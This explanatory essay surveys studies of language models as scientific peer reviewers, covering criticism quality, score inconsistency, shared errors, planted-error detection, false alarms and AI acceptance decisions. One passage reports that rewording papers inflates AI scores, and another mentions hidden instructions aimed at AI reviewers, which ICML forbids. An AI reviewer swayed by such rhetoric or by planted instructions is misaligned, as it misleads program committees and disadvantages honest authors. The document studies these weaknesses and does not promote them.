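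The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those human reviewers did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The study's design favored the AI reviewers here, because the researchers told them to raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers averaged 8.8, and a reviewer who lists everything will include more trivial points. Still, about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, so authors would have benefited from receiving both kinds of review.

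King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest case for AI reviews. They took 134 reviews that experts were paid well to write for a Harvard-run service that helps academics improve drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 papers. Claude's reviews did better on every criterion the researchers measured, contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, and invented no sources.

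Most of those judgements came from another AI model, GPT-5.5, which might favour AI writing. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and they also had former journal editors judge a sample. The result therefore deserves weight as evidence about feedback, but less as evidence about decisions, because the service asks reviewers to help with revision and not to focus on whether a particular journal should take the paper. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

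In a 2026 trial, AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. Baumann and colleagues report that participants in AAAI's survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. The participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

### Scores that depend on the run and the model

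An AI reviewer's criticism can be useful even if its score is unreliable. AI scores are much less dependable than AI criticisms, partly because the same model can score the same paper differently each time. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers.

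Counting only papers that get the same score in all ten runs can make an AI reviewer seem less consistent than it is. If each run had a 94.5% chance of producing a paper's usual score, all ten would match for only about 57% of papers. Consistency also differs between models. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which uses models to judge research submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

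A conference could reduce this variation by averaging several runs, but the choice of model matters far more. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave the same 150 ICLR papers to six AI reviewers. The strictest rated 7% of them "weak accept" or higher and the most generous rated 99% that way, while ICLR's acceptance rate was 27.4%. The models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. Some would therefore have produced very different lists of accepted papers even if a conference had corrected for generosity by accepting the top quarter of each model's ranking.

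Baumann and colleagues also compared scores from real reviews, using 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human and one AI-generated review. They tested how well each kind of score predicted the final decision. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, counting ties as half. For AI scores, the figure was 71%. The comparison probably favours humans, because most ICLR reviews were not AI-generated, so the typical human average combined more reviews and was less noisy. Area chairs may also have discounted reviews that looked AI-written. The test measures only how well scores predicted the committee's decision, not whether the reviews were right about the paper.

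### Models that make the same mistakes

AI reviewers resemble one another more than human reviewers do. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms and pairs of humans on 3%. The AI reviewers also shared 16 recurring weaknesses that the humans did not, including a poor grasp of normal practice in a subfield and a tendency to lose track of material spread across several files.

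Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 60 ICLR papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. Noise in the human scores explains part of that low figure, since two human reviewers' first-round ratings at ICLR 2026 correlated at only 0.20.

The correlation of 0.49 limits what a larger AI panel can achieve. Averaging removes the differences between AI reviewers and leaves what they share. With these figures, the average of a very large panel would correlate with human scores at

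0.15 / √0.49 = 0.21

So a hundred such reviewers together would agree with human opinion only slightly better than one does, and their near-unanimity could look like much stronger evidence than it is.

### Higher ratings for the same research

Authors can get a better rating from an AI reviewer by rewording a paper without adding content. Baumann and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.45 points.

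A gain of 0.45 points is large compared with the differences between papers. In human ratings at ICLR 2025, the part of the score that reviewers shared had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. AI scores may be spread differently, but a gain of that size could move a middling paper past many better ones.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that the effect of rewording a paper on its score depends on the reviewer and the paper. Low scores tended to rise after rewording and high ones to fall. Part of that pattern may be noise, because an unusually low score is likely to be followed by a higher one even if nothing changes. Telling the models to review strictly lowered overall scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently reduce the effect of rewording.

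Human reviewers also respond to good writing, and clearer writing improves a paper. A conference can forbid hidden instructions to AI reviewers, as ICML does, but it can hardly forbid authors to revise their prose. An author who revises only to make a paper easier to read may gain the same advantage as one who revises to raise its score.

### Finding errors

Error detection is easier to test than scoring because a planted error provides a right answer. In an early comparison with human reviewers, Shah used three altered versions of one paper. GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when steered towards it, and never found the third. Kim and colleagues, who include Shah, say that only one of the 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Although the experiment used a single paper and the model got hints that the reviewers did not, GPT-4, now an old model,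 did better than nearly all of the humans.

Newer tests use many more errors. In November 2025, Xi and colleagues tested five models on FLAWS, a set of 713 errors planted in papers that ICML had accepted, each meant to invalidate a central claim. GPT-5 did best. Its list of suspicious passages included the error 39.1% of the time when it could list ten passages, and 19.2% when it could list three. A person using it would have to read many passages without errors to find some of the planted ones, and would still miss most of them.

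A year later the best results were much higher. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints posted on a single day in July 2026. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The models got either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a long set of instructions on what to check.

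| System | Errors found, short request | Errors found, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical (several models with checking tools) | not applicable | 76.7% |

Two small models that other researchers had tuned to review machine learning papers found only 1.7% and 2.8% of the errors. One of them was trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews. Human reviewers seldom check details, so a model trained to write similar reviews may also fail to check them. These models were also far smaller than the others, which may partly explain their low rates.

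The 39% and 81% results come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure one year's progress. FLAWS contains only errors that break a central claim and requires the model to point to the right passage, while the newer test includes typos and blatant contradictions. The instructions matter too, since they raised Gemini's result by 40 percentage points. Language models planted the errors in both tests, and models may be better at finding errors of that kind.

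*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different task. Each model saw two descriptions of a machine learning experiment, identical except that one contained a flaw in the method, and had to choose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the descriptions in both orders, which would happen 25% of the time with random guessing. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Human checkers considered about 14% of the pairs they examined invalid, so even a perfect judge might score well below 100%.

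Models often changed their answer when the order of the designs changed, and they tended to choose a flawed design if it looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Actual reviewers have a harder job because they have no sound version of the experiment to compare against.

### False alarms

A checker that flags every sentence would find every error, so detection rates are of little use without the share of flags that are wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on unaltered copies of the preprints and counted the clearly wrong flags. On the machine learning papers, these made up 4.0% of flags from Skepthical and between 11.5% and 22.7% from single models with detailed instructions. GPT-5.5, the best detector, was clearly wrong in 9 of its 69 flags (13%). These rates are similar to the 17% of flags that human checkers rejected when researchers ran GPT-5 on published papers.

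Warnings about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the benchmark rejected 67% of them on the machine learning papers, compared with 3% of warnings about general matters. But the benchmark used Skepthical's own software to check the mathematics, so a mistake in that software could make Skepthical look better and its competitors worse. Other language models made most of the remaining judgements, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

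Nine false claims in 15 papers is a small burden for someone reading one paper, but at that rate, checking the 40,458 papers in the early ICLR 2027 data would produce about 24,000 false claims. Someone would have to check each one before using it against an author, and a false claim about a proof can take an expert hours to dismiss.

### What changes for preprints and committees

Preprints without readers gain the most from AI checking. Litvak paid about $0.30 per psychology paper to run GPT-5.5, which found 71 of 100 planted errors. At that price, checking all 42,152 papers submitted to arXiv in October 2026 would have cost less than $13,000. The check would give some scrutiny to work by unknown authors, which often gets none from the public, but it would not show that a paper matters or that its data are real.

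Authors can also use AI to check a paper before anyone else sees it. Google offered an AI tool to people preparing ICML 2026 submissions, and it gave feedback on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who used the tool. Of those with theoretical work, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experiments said it had prompted them to run new ones.

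These results come from Google researchers and the conference's chairs. The survey received only 869 responses, probably from the more enthusiastic users, and nobody independently checked the reported gaps. Still, an author who spends an hour repairing a proof has presumably found a real error, and fixing it before submission means reviewers don't have to find it.

If authors and committees use the same checker, the committee's check will find much less. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeats found no additional errors. Combining all the systems raised the total found from 71 to 93, so a committee would do better to use a model that its authors probably didn't use. Every system missed the remaining seven errors, all of which were omissions where Litvak had deleted something the reader needed, such as a statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

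Committees could use the time AI saves on checking to judge whether a paper's question is worthwhile and its experiments are fair. In the ICML survey, 76.3% of reviewers who used AI said it reduced the time they spent, while 12.5% said they spent more. The survey does not show how reviewers used the time they saved, and overloaded reviewers may simply finish sooner.

The same technology also increases the number of submissions. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026) reports that NeurIPS found substantial signs of AI text throughout 273 of the track's 969 submissions (28.2%). That doesn't mean a model wrote every word, and an AI-assisted paper can be good. But models make it easy to produce a paper with tidy prose and correct arithmetic, so these qualities no longer show that the authors took much care. Readers and reviewers have to look for stronger evidence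 of value, and they have more papers to check.

### Whether AI should decide

The case for letting a model make acceptance decisions starts with how poorly the present system works. If human committees judged the same submissions again, they would replace about half of the papers they accepted, and the reviews for ICLR 2027 alone took an estimated 188 working years. A conference could run a fixed model several times on every paper for a small fraction of that effort, and authors could get decisions within days.

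There is some evidence that a model can select papers about as well as human reviewers. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. For 678 ICLR 2025 papers, its predictions correlated with later citations at about 0.25, about as strongly as human review scores did. Both correlations are weak, but if the two are equally good guides to influence, the cheaper one is more attractive. However, a system built to predict committees' decisions may also reproduce their prejudices, including any against unfashionable topics.

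Consistency is also a disadvantage when the judge is wrong. A sound but unusual paper that one human committee rejects still has a fair chance with the next. If every conference used the same model and it rated the paper poorly, every submission would probably fail. Conferences could use different models, but the models' shared weaknesses would remain, and a paper's acceptance would again depend on which model reviewed it.

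Rewording papers to please an AI reviewer is the more immediate obstacle. If a conference let a model decide which papers to accept, authors would have a strong reason to write for that model, and those who did would take places from others. Baumann and colleagues therefore argue that no AI system should write reviews until it preserves a variety of opinions and resists this kind of manipulation. They consider these conditions insufficient on their own, because a conference would still have to settle who is responsible for a wrong decision.

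Their objection is much stronger against AI decisions than against AI error reports. An author can answer a claim that equation 7 has the wrong sign, and a third person can check who is right, but neither can check a score of 5 in the same way. Researchers seem to make a similar distinction. In the ICML survey, Kim and colleagues found that 53.9% supported some trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, but respondents were much less willing to let reviewers use AI to assess originality or significance.
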